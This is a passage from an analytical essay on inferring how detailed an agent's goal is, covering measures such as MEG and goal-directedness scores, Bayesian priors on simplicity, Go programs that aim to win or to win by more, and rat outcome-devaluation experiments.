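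Scoring the second match alone would not have separated the goals. A player who always takes the steady plan there scores 0.69 for winning and also 0.69 for winning widely, although the steady plan is the worse one for a wide win. An agent that reliably gets the worst result scores as high on MEG as one that reliably gets the best, since neither result is likely to be an accident. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that is negative for agents that do worse than random choice, which would give this player 0.69 for winning and −0.69 for winning widely.

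MEG covers only the situations an agent's policy leads it into. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores, for example if they differ only in the first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that changing the environment could help distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour well only in the original conditions.

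### An agent that looks choosier than it is

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 0.3 chance of pushing it one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent gets +10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

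In one experiment, they extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four, and worked out an optimal policy for each. They calculated two scores for each policy. The known-utility score uses the reward function for which the policy is optimal. The unknown-utility score uses the function of the agent's position that best predicts the policy, which they searched for with a small neural network.

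| Squares in the goal region | Known-utility score | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With four goal squares, the reward function the agent was maximising scores 18.9, while the best function the search found scores 35.4. The agent loses a point for every step it spends outside the region, so it heads for the nearest goal squares. Maps of where it spends its time show that it consistently aims for the same part of the region, so its policy is just as good for a narrower goal that includes only that part. Fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, so the agent's success counts as stronger evidence for it, as with the agent that always picks square 1.

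This experiment is especially useful because the experimenters know which reward function produced each policy. Anyone who assumed that the highest-scoring goal was the agent's own would attribute too fine a goal to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states more generally that the measure can show that an agent's behaviour comes close to maximising some function, but not that this function is the agent's own.

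The known-utility scores fall over the first three region sizes, but the score for four squares is higher than for three. MacDermott and colleagues summarise the scores as falling when the task gets easier. In the four-square example above, the policy stayed the same while the goal got coarser. In CliffWorld, each region has its own optimal policy, so both the goal and the policy change from row to row, and the score is not guaranteed to fall every time.

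In the first row, a search over utility functions scored 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the actual reward function, though the search should do at least as well. The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower limit. Scores in this row also varied more between runs, with a reported spread of ±2.6 compared with at most ±0.6 in the other rows.

In another experiment, the agent acted at random a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise took the best action. When 10% of its actions were random, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best function the search found. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

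At 10%, the function from the search scored about ten times as high as the true reward. The pattern of mistakes probably explains much of this gap. MEG's predictors make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this agent's mistakes were as likely to take it towards the cliff as in any other direction. A utility function can therefore score well by fitting both an agent's aims and its errors.

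### What counts as an outcome

With enough detail, a goal can be made to fit any behaviour. If an agent never chooses at random, and a utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes, its policy is the only optimal one, so it gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it would be of little use to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes. At the opposite extreme, if every outcome satisfies the goal, all policies are equally good, the only maximum entropy policy is random choice, and every agent scores zero.

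Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, describe a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20° whatever happens. An observer can say its goal is to set the temperature to 20°. Since every system with outputs fits some goal in this way, they argue that any measure of agency depends on prior choices, including which goals are meaningful. They call these choices a reference frame, and leave open how to select one.

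MacDermott and colleagues make the choice by naming target variables. The observer decides which features of the world the agent might care about, leaves out the agent's own actions, and considers only utility functions of those features. In CliffWorld, the target variable was the agent's position. As an alternative, they mention penalizing complicated utility functions.

Target variables limit how fine a goal can be. If the mouse's target is just whether it gets cheese, every utility function is a rescaled version of one of three: one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese and one that is indifferent.

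The observer can also miss a finer goal by leaving something relevant out of the target. Suppose that, in the four-square example, someone tells the agent to go to square 1 or square 2, each with probability ½, and it always obeys. If the target is only the square it reaches, the agent looks like the one that splits its choices evenly, and its highest possible score is 0.69. If the target also includes the instruction, the observer can test the finer goal of reaching the instructed square, which scores 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction for agents of this kind.

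They warn that the score may depend on whether the target is a yes-or-no variable or a fine-grained one with many values. Their Theorem 4.1 shows which way the effect goes. If an agent's decisions affect T only through S, then its score with S as the target is at least as high as its score with T as the target.

The proof converts any utility function over T into an equivalent one over S by giving each value of S the average utility of the values of T it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so every predictor available for T is also available for S. The best predictor the observer can find using S is therefore at least as good as the best one using T.

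MacDermott and colleagues use the theorem to explain intermediate goals. If an agent's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, and the agent is goal-directed towards next week, then it is also goal-directed towards tomorrow. They call these goals pseudo-terminal because the agent appears to want them for their own sake. If a hungry mouse can affect its hunger only by eating cheese, its score for eating cheese will be at least as high as its score for being full. MEG therefore can't show that the mouse would lose interest in the cheese after a meal of grain.

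The theorem also applies when T is a coarser description of S. For instance, the agent's exact square determines whether it is on either square 1 or square 2. So if the observer always uses the best available utility function, adding detail to the target can raise the score but never lower it. A high score for a detailed target doesn't show that the agent cares about the detail. A rise in the score shows that the detail improved the predictions, which the instruction did, but a habit of picking square 1 would improve them too.

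Adding detail to the actions can have the opposite effect. Suppose the observer distinguishes a hundred routes into square 1 and still counts one action for each of the other squares. An agent that always takes the same route into square 1 now has 103 actions, of which 100 satisfy the finer goal. Its score for that goal falls from 1.39 to log(103/100), or 0.03, although its behavior has not changed.

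### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard object that measures like MEG give strange results when an agent can't influence whether it succeeds. They conclude from the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese that the definition is too permissive and makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

One reply is Proposition 3.3 of MacDermott and colleagues, which states that MEG is zero if the agent's decisions don't affect the utility. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the only maximum entropy policy is random choice, which can't predict behaviour better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard answer in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are right that the scores are equal, but a score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of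 the goal. MEG is too strict in this case, because a mouse that searches an empty grid for cheese scores zero for a goal it has. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse enters whichever way it goes. They doubt that the proposition settles this case, since the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. But the score is zero here too, because a zero score requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The score can rise above zero if the observer describes the outcomes in more detail. If entering the black hole from the left and entering it from the right count as different outcomes, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 0.69 for the goal of entering from the left.

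### Allowing for ability

A low score for a finer goal may mean that the agent doesn't have the goal, or that it isn't good enough to achieve it. A beginner who tries to win by six games may win by six no more often than by three. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two explanations by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could do with the abilities it has:

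GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the agent's abilities − random performance)

An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and an agent that does no better than chance scores 0.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by dividing a task into smaller ones. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing among three to five blocks of unknown height. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They recorded its errors there, then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by an agent that made errors of the same size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulation showed how well the model would do if it measured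 as carefully as it could.

Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of this standard on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

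The formula gives different results from MEG in the four-square example. An agent choosing at random reaches square 1 or 2 half the time and square 1 a quarter of the time. The table includes a third agent that can steer towards the pair but can't control which square it lands on.

| Agent | MEG, square 1 or 2 | MEG, square 1 | GD, square 1 or 2 | GD, square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches square 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
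| Splits evenly, but could choose | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Splits evenly and can't choose | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |

GD does not favour the finer goal just because it is harder to satisfy by chance. The agent that always reaches square 1 gets the maximum score for both goals, which is reasonable because it does as well as possible on both. The measure also distinguishes between the two agents that split evenly between the squares. If an agent could have reached square 1 every time but didn't, it probably wasn't trying to reach that square in particular. If it had no way to choose between the squares, its record doesn't count against the finer goal. Allowing for ability therefore prevents some mistakes about how detailed a goal is, but it leaves more ties between goals.

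Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the same approach could deal with cases like the black hole. But when every policy is equally good, the best performance equals random performance, so the formula becomes 0/0 and GD is undefined, whereas MEG is zero.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and they acknowledge that it may have other goals. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish tasks promptly. A model that measures each block once may be trying half-heartedly to build the tallest tower, or doing its best to build a tall tower in few steps. An observer could check by subtracting a small penalty for each measurement from the model's performance and recalculating its goal-directedness score. But an observer who is free to choose the penalty after seeing the results can make many degrees of carelessness look optimal.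 The penalty therefore has to be set from other evidence, such as the model's behaviour on a different task.

### Measures from 2026

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use a yes-or-no test instead of a score. Part of a system counts as an agent with a given utility function if its policy is the best response in every context that the causal model allows, including contexts that never arose. If the model includes a context in which a goal and a finer version of it require different policies, that part can pass the test for at most one of them.

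The test still accepts an empty goal, the utility function that gives every outcome the same value, because every policy is a best response for it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour also changes between at least two contexts. This rules out the broken thermostat but not the empty goal, because a mouse that changes its route when someone moves the cheese is a non-trivial agent both for getting cheese and for the empty goal. MEG, by contrast, gives the empty goal a score of zero.

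Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly interested in how finely an observer should divide up a system. One of their examples is a learning program with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor's goal is to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither part has the reward itself as its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarser model, which treats the program as one agent maximising reward, correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the more detailed model. The goal an observer finds therefore depends on how finely the agent is described, as well as on how finely outcomes are described.

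They also tested how much accuracy a coarser description loses. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. When each country adopted its median voter's choice, the prediction error was 89% lower than if they had assumed the levels would stay the same. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% higher than under that assumption.

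Comparing an agent with the best possible policy can hide a preference that only affects its choice between equally good options. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a grid with two equally short routes to its target, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Because both routes were optimal, taking the one with the key didn't count as an error. The share of optimal moves was 76.0%, slightly higher than the 74.3% in an identical grid without the key. The researchers found the bias towards the key only because they also counted how often the model picked it up.

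## Can simplicity or statistical fit pick the right level of detail?

An observer who picks the goal with the highest MEG score will tend to attribute goals that are too detailed, as in CliffWorld. An obvious remedy is to treat detailed goals as less likely from the start, so that the observer attributes one only when the agent's behaviour provides enough evidence to outweigh its lower starting probability.

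Bayesian inference combines the two considerations. The observer gives each candidate goal a prior probability, before seeing any behaviour, and then compares how probable each goal makes the behaviour:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | finer goal) / P(behaviour | coarser goal)

The ratio on the right usually favours the finer goal when the behaviour satisfies both, because the agent had fewer ways to achieve the finer one. A prior that favours short descriptions makes the starting odds favour the coarser goal, because each extra condition makes a description longer.

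### Four squares

In an invented example, any of four squares on a grid satisfies the coarser goal, but only the northern one satisfies the finer goal. The observer starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the finer goal, and the agent ends on the northern square in every run. An agent with the finer goal would always end there. If an agent with the coarser goal would choose evenly among the four squares, it would end there a quarter of the time, so each run multiplies the odds for the finer goal by 4. Those odds are 64 to 100 after three runs and 256 to 100 after four, a probability of 72%.

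Now suppose that an agent with the coarser goal goes to the nearest of the four squares, and that the northern one is nearest to where it starts. It would also end there every time. The factor is then 1, so the odds against the finer goal are still 100 to 1 after a thousand runs.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent with the coarser goal would always go to the nearest square, and a 99% chance that it would choose evenly among the squares. The observer has to average the two cases, weighted by those chances. After four runs to the nearest square, the odds for the finer goal are about 72 to 100. More runs of the same test bring the odds closer to even but never past it, because a coarser-goal agent that always goes to the nearest square would produce the same results. To make the finer goal the more probable one, the observer would have to change the test, for instance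 by starting the agent nearer to another square.

The calculation also assumes that the observer had the northern square in mind beforehand. Suppose instead that the odds are 100 to 1 against the agent wanting one particular square, whichever it is, and that all four are equally likely. The first run then doesn't favor either kind of goal, because an agent with either kind would end up on one of the four squares. The finer goal becomes the more probable one on the fifth run instead of the fourth.

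### The size principle

Psychologists who study how people learn concepts from examples call this advantage of narrower hypotheses the size principle. Suppose a computer picks a set of numbers between 1 and 100, then draws 20, 40 and 90 from it at random. These draws are 5³ = 125 times as probable if the set is the 10 multiples of ten than if it is the 50 even numbers. But if someone else chose the three numbers and the computer only confirmed that they were in its set, both sets would explain its answers equally well. An agent that is equally likely to choose any satisfying square is like the computer drawing its own examples. If the agent instead goes to the nearest satisfying square, its starting position determines the example, much as when someone else chooses the numbers.

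*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) applies the principle to task goals. When a demonstration fits two hypotheses, the more restrictive one gets the greater likelihood. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to infer rules for tasks such as setting a dinner table. A candidate rule is a list of conditions, such as completing a certain step or doing one step before another. The researchers had no model of how people produce demonstrations, so they treated every combination of met and unmet conditions as equally likely. As a result, each extra condition in a rule doubles the rule's likelihood if the demonstration meets it. The inferred rules were over 90% similar to the true ones, both in a synthetic task and in table setting.

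The observer's conclusion depends on the prior. A single tennis victory with ten incidental yes-or-no facts fits 1,024 goals that include winning. If these goals start out equally probable and each condition doubles the likelihood, then after one match each of the ten conditions has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the player's goal. The observer would expect her to have wanted six or seven of them. Shah and colleagues' prior includes many of the conditions independently, each with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, one match raises it only to about 2%. But if a fact stays the same for seven matches, the odds that the player wanted it reach 128 to 99, a probability of about 56%.

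This happens even if the player had no influence over the fact. If all seven matches took place in daylight, daylight becomes part of the inferred goal. Teachers can prevent such mistakes by varying whatever doesn't matter, because one acceptable demonstration that breaks a condition almost rules out that condition as part of the goal.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) avoids the daylight problem by accounting for how often random actions would satisfy each goal. After n demonstrations, a goal's probability is proportional to exp(n × I), where I is calculated with the same formula as the MEG scores for one square and two. If every match takes place in daylight, adding "in daylight" to a goal changes neither the agent's success rate nor that of random actions, so it doesn't increase I. But the method gives all goals the same prior,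 except that it excludes those the agent satisfies less often than random actions would. The most probable goal is therefore the one with the highest I, and its lead grows exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Bayesian inference with a flat prior thus favors finer goals, as MEG does, and does so more strongly.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also mention a runner whose only goal is to win a race. If every moment on the track carries some risk of losing, this runner will go as fast as possible. If an observer assumed that someone who only wants to win is indifferent to speed, they would count each fast race as evidence that the runner wanted to be fast.

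### Putting simplicity into the prior

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018) describe a prior that favours simple goals. They want to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to maximise a utility function, rather than a device, which follows fixed rules for reacting to its inputs. This requires averaging over all the utility functions the agent might have, so each needs a weight. They propose 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function, so each additional bit halves the prior probability.

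In these units, prior odds of 100 to 1 against the finer goal correspond to a description about 6.6 bits longer. Each run in the four-square example provides 2 bits of evidence if a coarser-goal agent chooses evenly. The penalty for detail applies once, while the evidence accumulates, so the prior can only delay the point at which the finer goal becomes more probable. The strength of the penalty is also a choice. Orseau and colleagues suggest 2^(−2ℓ) for one version of their method, in which the ordinary weights would make almost everything look like an agent. In the four-square example, this would raise the starting odds against the finer goal to 10,000 to 1 and the number of runs needed from four to seven.

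Their likelihood has the size principle built in. Apart from occasional mistakes, the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal, and if several are equally good, it picks each with the same probability. A coarser goal often makes more actions equally good, so each has a lower probability under that goal. If two goals always make the same actions best, the agent's behaviour never changes the prior odds between them. In the first invented tennis match, for example, an observer who concludes that the player just wants to win is relying entirely on the prior.

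In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues gave four candidate goals equal weight instead of using the simplicity prior. A triangle moved through a grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon, and each goal was to reach one of them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as likely as the device description did. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough, but not when it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. None of the four goals was a more specific version of another, in the way that reaching the magenta balloon is a more specific version of reaching any balloon, so the experiments did not test whether the method finds the right level of detail.

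### Goals missing from the list

A Bayesian observer can only divide probability among the goals under consideration. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) inferred goals from the moves of agents that plan only a limited way ahead and sometimes fail. Their tasks had between three and twenty possible goals, such as collecting one of three gems. They acknowledge that they considered only finite sets of goals, although the goals people pursue are easily infinite in number, and that they treated every goal as final, although many are steps towards others. If an agent wants the red gem only to pay for something, or wants it before a certain time, this method can at best infer that the agent wants the red gem.

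If the list of possible goals is infinite, some goals must be treated as more probable than others, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Some researchers build complex goals out of simpler parts. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, for example, represents desires as small programs, which can express that an agent wants things in a certain order or would accept alternatives. This allows finer and finer goals to be stated, but the observer still has to search among them.

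A later model by Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, suggests how people might search. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word, which could be any of the 145 to 807 English words of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. The model proposes a few words that would complete what is already on the tower, then discards those that make the person's moves irrational. If "i" goes on top of "nk", the model might propose "pink". If "t" then goes on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the person would have to remove the "t" to use the "p".

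This model matched people's guesses better than exact inference over all the words did, and the version limited to two guesses at a time matched them best. People may therefore settle on a level of detail partly because finer goals never occur to them. The model's prior came from how often English speakers use each word, so a long, common word could have a higher prior probability than a short, rare one. An observer of tennis could similarly base a prior on how often players try to win by a wide margin, for example in tournaments that use games won to break ties.

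### Simple in which language?

Whether a finer goal has a longer description depends on the words available. Suppose each additional word makes a goal ten times less likely. If a language has a single word, "marked", for the set of four squares, the coarser goal is "marked" and the finer goal is "marked and northern". The finer goal takes two more words, so the prior odds, before the agent has moved, are 100 to 1 against it. Another language has a word for each square but none for the set. The finer goal is then "north" and the coarser goal is "north or east or south or west", which takes six more words, so the prior odds are a million to one in favour of the finer goal.

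The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words support different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Which word seems simpler depends on the vocabulary a person starts with. We have to mention the date to define "grue", but someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention it to define "green". Similarly, a mouse's behaviour this year fits both the goal of finding cheese and the goal of finding cheese until New Year and lemons afterwards. The second goal looks contrived to anyone who thinks in terms of cheese and lemons.

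Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, acknowledge that priors based on program length depend on the choice of programming language. Switching between two languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation program. But this amount can be arbitrarily large, and a language could even represent somebody's favourite hypothesis with the single character "0". Which languages are reasonable is an old question, and it remains open unless some properties are simply more natural than others, as the philosopher David Lewis thought. In the four-square example, a difference of 20 bits would take ten runs to overcome, but no number of runs will overcome it if the two goals lead to the same behaviour.

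An observer can narrow the choice by studying which distinctions the agent makes. *Goal-directedness*, a post about explaining behaviour by goals, describes an animal that can't tell poisonous berries from sweet ones. A poisonous berry is worth −100 to it and a sweet one +2, so it does best to avoid both kinds if more than about one bush in fifty is poisonous. It makes more sense to describe the animal's goal using its own categories than to conclude that it dislikes sweet berries, as an observer who can tell the berries apart might. Similarly, if a mouse can't tell mozzarella from other cheese, an observer has no reason to describe its goal using a separate word for mozzarella.

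### Preferences and ways of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity would not be enough even if everyone agreed on a language. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. Their observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and must work out which planner and reward function produced it.

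Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. In one, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for what the person does and 0 for anything else. In another, the person has no preferences, and the planner produces the policy regardless of the reward. A third pair reverses the first, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and a reward function that gives −1 for what the person does.

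All three pairs are also nearly as simple as possible, because a short program can construct each of them from the policy, and any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Reversing both parts of any pair gives another of about the same length, with the same behaviour and opposite preferences. A prior based on simplicity therefore gives no way to tell whether people love or hate what they choose.

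The pair that most people would find reasonable is probably more complicated. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a bottle of wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their argument informally and call it a conjecture.

A similar trick works on coarser and finer goals. We can describe a tennis player as wanting wide wins and planning well, or as just wanting to win but having a planner that treats narrow wins as defeats. The second description moves the condition about the margin from the goal to the planner, and the total length is about the same. Both descriptions predict that she will take the risky plan in the second invented match, so a separating test can decide between them only for an observer who has already ruled out the second planner.

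An explanation can also put the detail in the agent's beliefs. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. If the observer assumes that wasps get what they want, the goal of ending up in the trap explains this better than the goal of collecting sugar. Adding the wasp's false belief that it can get out again makes the sugar explanation longer but much more plausible. The post conjectures that an explanation can fit any behaviour if just one of its parts is complicated enough, be it the agent's goal, its reasoning, its picture of the world or the limits on its knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument more or less establishes this for reasoning.

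### What observers can assume instead

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and which they can't have learned from observation alone. One might be that people don't systematically choose what they like least. Another is that if a planner consistently treats some wins as defeats, the distinction belongs in the goal. This assumption would resolve the case of the tennis player. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions like these will be enough when combined with sufficient data. They think it is too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random errors, because many human errors are systematic.

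One alternative is to specify the kinds of mistakes an agent can make. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that allows for planning too few steps ahead, carrying out the wrong action and temporarily confusing a goal with a similar one. In one test, an agent used up its keys and locked itself out of reach of the gem it wanted. People still inferred the right gem, and so did the model. When a model allowed only for random errors in action, its inferences shifted towards a gem the agent could still reach. In another test, an agent stacked the letters "paer", and people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". An observer who didn't allow for misspelling would have had to infer a stranger goal.

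The assumptions don't always have to be exactly right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 method assumes a particular way of planning, but the researchers also tested it on five people, whose planning they didn't know. Three quarters of the way through a task, its top guess was correct in 79% of cases when the possible goals were three gems and in 73% when they were five words. But these goals called for visibly different actions. A coarser goal and a finer one may differ only in how the agent chooses among outcomes that satisfy both, and in that case a small error in the assumed way of planning can reverse the conclusion.

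Information from inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think her hand is good enough to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

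If Alice were a program, an observer could tell from the code which of two versions she was. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the observer would have to assume that the variables mean what their names suggest, and if Alice were human, would first have to find the corresponding states in her brain.

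## Which experiments have separated a goal from a close variant?

Programs that play the board game Go are good first cases because their programmers wrote down what the programs should maximise. Two players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. The player who moves second gets bonus points, called komi, as compensation. Each game has a winning margin as well as a winner. Some programs aim only to win, while others also aim for a higher score.

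### Winning and winning by more

DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, with no reward for a larger margin. In May 2017, the program beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning by taking the path it estimates to be most certain, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). Spectators could not learn about margins from its match against Lee Sedol the year before, because every game ended in resignation before scoring.

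Caution is one reason for small margins. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give another. When a program is almost certain to win, good moves and moves that throw away points leave it with almost the same chance of winning, so it has little reason to prefer the good ones. Their own program, SAI, estimates that chance from the expected lead:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead))

The number β is higher when the program's estimate is more certain. If β is 0.5, a move that keeps a 20-point lead gives a 99.995% chance of winning, and a move that lets the lead shrink to 15 points gives 99.945%. A program that chooses moves only to maximize its chance of winning therefore loses only 0.05 percentage points by playing the worse move.

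Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a program that also values the score. Its utility for a final margin of x points is

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. In the second, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin the program predicts at the start of its search for a move, and c sets how much the score matters. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The second term stays between −c and c, so any win is worth more than any defeat.

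KataGo still does more than use the margin to break ties. Suppose it can choose between a safe win by 10.5 points on a full-sized board and a risky line of play that will end in either a win by 20.5 points or a defeat by half a point. With c at 0.4, the safe win is worth 1, the bigger win about 1.12 and the defeat about −1.13. KataGo should take the risk if the chance of losing is no more than about 5%. On the scale from the invented tennis matches, where a defeat is worth 0 and a wide win 1, KataGo's narrow win is worth about 0.95. A player with that value would choose the steady plan in the second match, and so would AlphaGo. To tell the two programs apart, an observer would need a test in which playing for a much bigger margin only slightly raises the risk of losing.

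The value of a bigger margin also changes during a game, because KataGo resets x₀ before each move. Winning by 20.5 instead of 10.5 adds 0.12 to its utility when the expected margin is 10.5, but only 0.05 when the expected margin is 40.5. No single utility function of the final margin therefore describes KataGo throughout a game, and an observer who assumed one would infer different functions from different stages of the same game.

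One benefit of valuing the score, according to KataGo's documentation, is less slack play in the endgame. But KataGo and AlphaGo also differ in how they were trained and how strong they are, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in their play is due to their goals.

SAI allows a cleaner comparison because the same network can play with different goals. Trying to win by more than n points is the same as trying to win after giving the opponent n points, so SAI can pursue the finer goal by evaluating each move as if its lead were n points smaller. With 18 points subtracted, the two moves in the example above have winning chances of 73% and 18%, instead of both being close to 100%.

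Morandin and colleagues tested this on a small 9×9 board. The score-seeking versions switched to the finer goal only when their estimated chance of winning was above 50%. The table shows averages over three strong networks playing White.

| Opponent | How much SAI seeks score | Games won | Average margin when it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same network | Not at all | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| The same network | Mildly | 64.2% | 17.5 |
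| The same network | Strongly | 52.5% | 22.4 |
| A weaker network | Not at all | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| A weaker network | Mildly | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| A weaker network | Strongly | 90.7% | 36.2 |

These results alone are enough to infer a good deal about the goals. Against the weaker network, the mildly score-seeking version won by ten more points on average without losing more games. The version that aimed only to win had therefore passed up points that would not have reduced its wins. An agent that used the margin even as a tie-breaker would have taken those points if it could find them. Against an equal opponent, the strongly score-seeking version won far fewer games, so the margin was more than a tie-breaker for it.

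An observer who watches only one Go program may mistake its indifference to the margin of victory for weak play. Morandin and colleagues gave two strong amateur players 40 unlabelled games, all won against the same weaker network. SAI had won half of them while playing for a high score. Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo's design and aims only to win, had won the rest. The amateurs found moves that were worse than necessary in nine of Leela Zero's 20 games and in two of SAI's. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0.

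Leela Zero won 359 of its 400 games against the other program, although anyone judging by the games described above would probably think it was the weaker player. The result gives an observer good reason to attribute its slack moves to its goal rather than a lack of skill. That goal still might not be winning, since a program might have learned to hold a certain share of the board that usually wins. Changing the komi would help to tell these goals apart. A program whose goal is to win should try to gain as many extra points as the new komi takes away, while one that aims for a fixed share of the board has no reason to play differently.

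### Food in general or one food

In outcome devaluation, an experimenter makes one food less attractive to a rat. The psychologists Christopher Adams, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much to develop this method. A hungry rat first learns that pressing one lever earns one food and pressing another earns a different food. In *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats*, the foods were chocolate pellets and sweetened condensed milk. The rats ate as much as they liked of one food for an hour, then spent five minutes with both levers and no food. Two days later, the experimenters repeated the procedure with the other food.

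A rat that just wants food has no reason to avoid the pellet lever after filling up on pellets. If it wants the specific food each lever earns, it should press less for pellets and keep pressing for milk. The experimenters withhold food during the test so that the rat can't discover then that pellets have lost their appeal, and has to choose using what it remembers about each lever and what it now feels like eating.

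The two foods can be quite similar. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* used sucrose and maltodextrin, which are both carbohydrates. After an hour with one of them, 16 rats spent nine minutes with both levers. They pressed significantly less on the lever for the food they had just eaten than on the other one (F(1, 15) = 31.63, p < 0.001). In the next stage, when the rats were barely pressing either lever of their own accord, there was no detectable difference.

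Other experiments have checked that the meal makes rats tired of one food and doesn't just fill them up. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* compared two groups of rats with different brain lesions. One group ate 9.9 grams on average before the test and the other 5.5 grams, but both strongly preferred the lever for the food they hadn't eaten (F(1, 12) = 37.8, p < 0.0001). When the experimenters offered them both foods afterwards, the rats also ate less of the one they had already eaten.

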